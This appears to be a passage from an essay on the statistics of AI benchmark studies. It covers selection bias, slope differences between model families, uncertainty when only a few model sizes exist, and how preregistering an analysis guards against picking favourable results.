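Correcting for selection assumes that the sample comes from a larger population. Pollsters can adjust a sample to match a country's adults, but there is no agreed population of AI models. Researchers would have to decide whether to include abandoned training runs, every modified copy of an open model, or models that developers have yet to build. Sha and Zhao's data include more than 8,400 model evaluations from about 700 families, so the population would look very different depending on whether researchers counted models or families. Sha and Zhao treat effective dimensionality as a property of a benchmark and a particular set of models together, and recommend recalculating it as new models appear.

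This is a good objection to claims about how safety changes with scale in models generally. It is weaker against a study of models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same recipe. Such a study tests what happens to safety when that developer makes the model larger and changes as little else as possible. Answering that causal question does not require a population of models, but the developer must still publish every size, including any that turned out badly.

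But the answer may hold only for that recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports slopes of capability against compute of 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain the lower figure for Llama 3.1. If slopes vary this much between generations from one developer, a safety trend in one family is weak evidence about another.

Controlled families also contain few models. With four sizes, each ten times the last, and an estimated scatter of 0.05 around the fitted line, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±0.10 per tenfold increase in size. With three sizes it is about ±0.45, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. Adding a fourth size therefore helps far more than reanalyzing the same three, but training or testing a model ten times larger can be very expensive.

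When researchers run many checks on a small sample, some will reverse the trend by chance. Three options for each of seven choices give 2,187 possible analyses. Researchers can limit this problem by choosing the main analysis in advance and reporting the alternatives alongside it. Zhu published an analysis plan before collecting the data, and recorded the fall of 14.9 points as a failed prediction even though the prediction would have passed under two other versions of the analysis.
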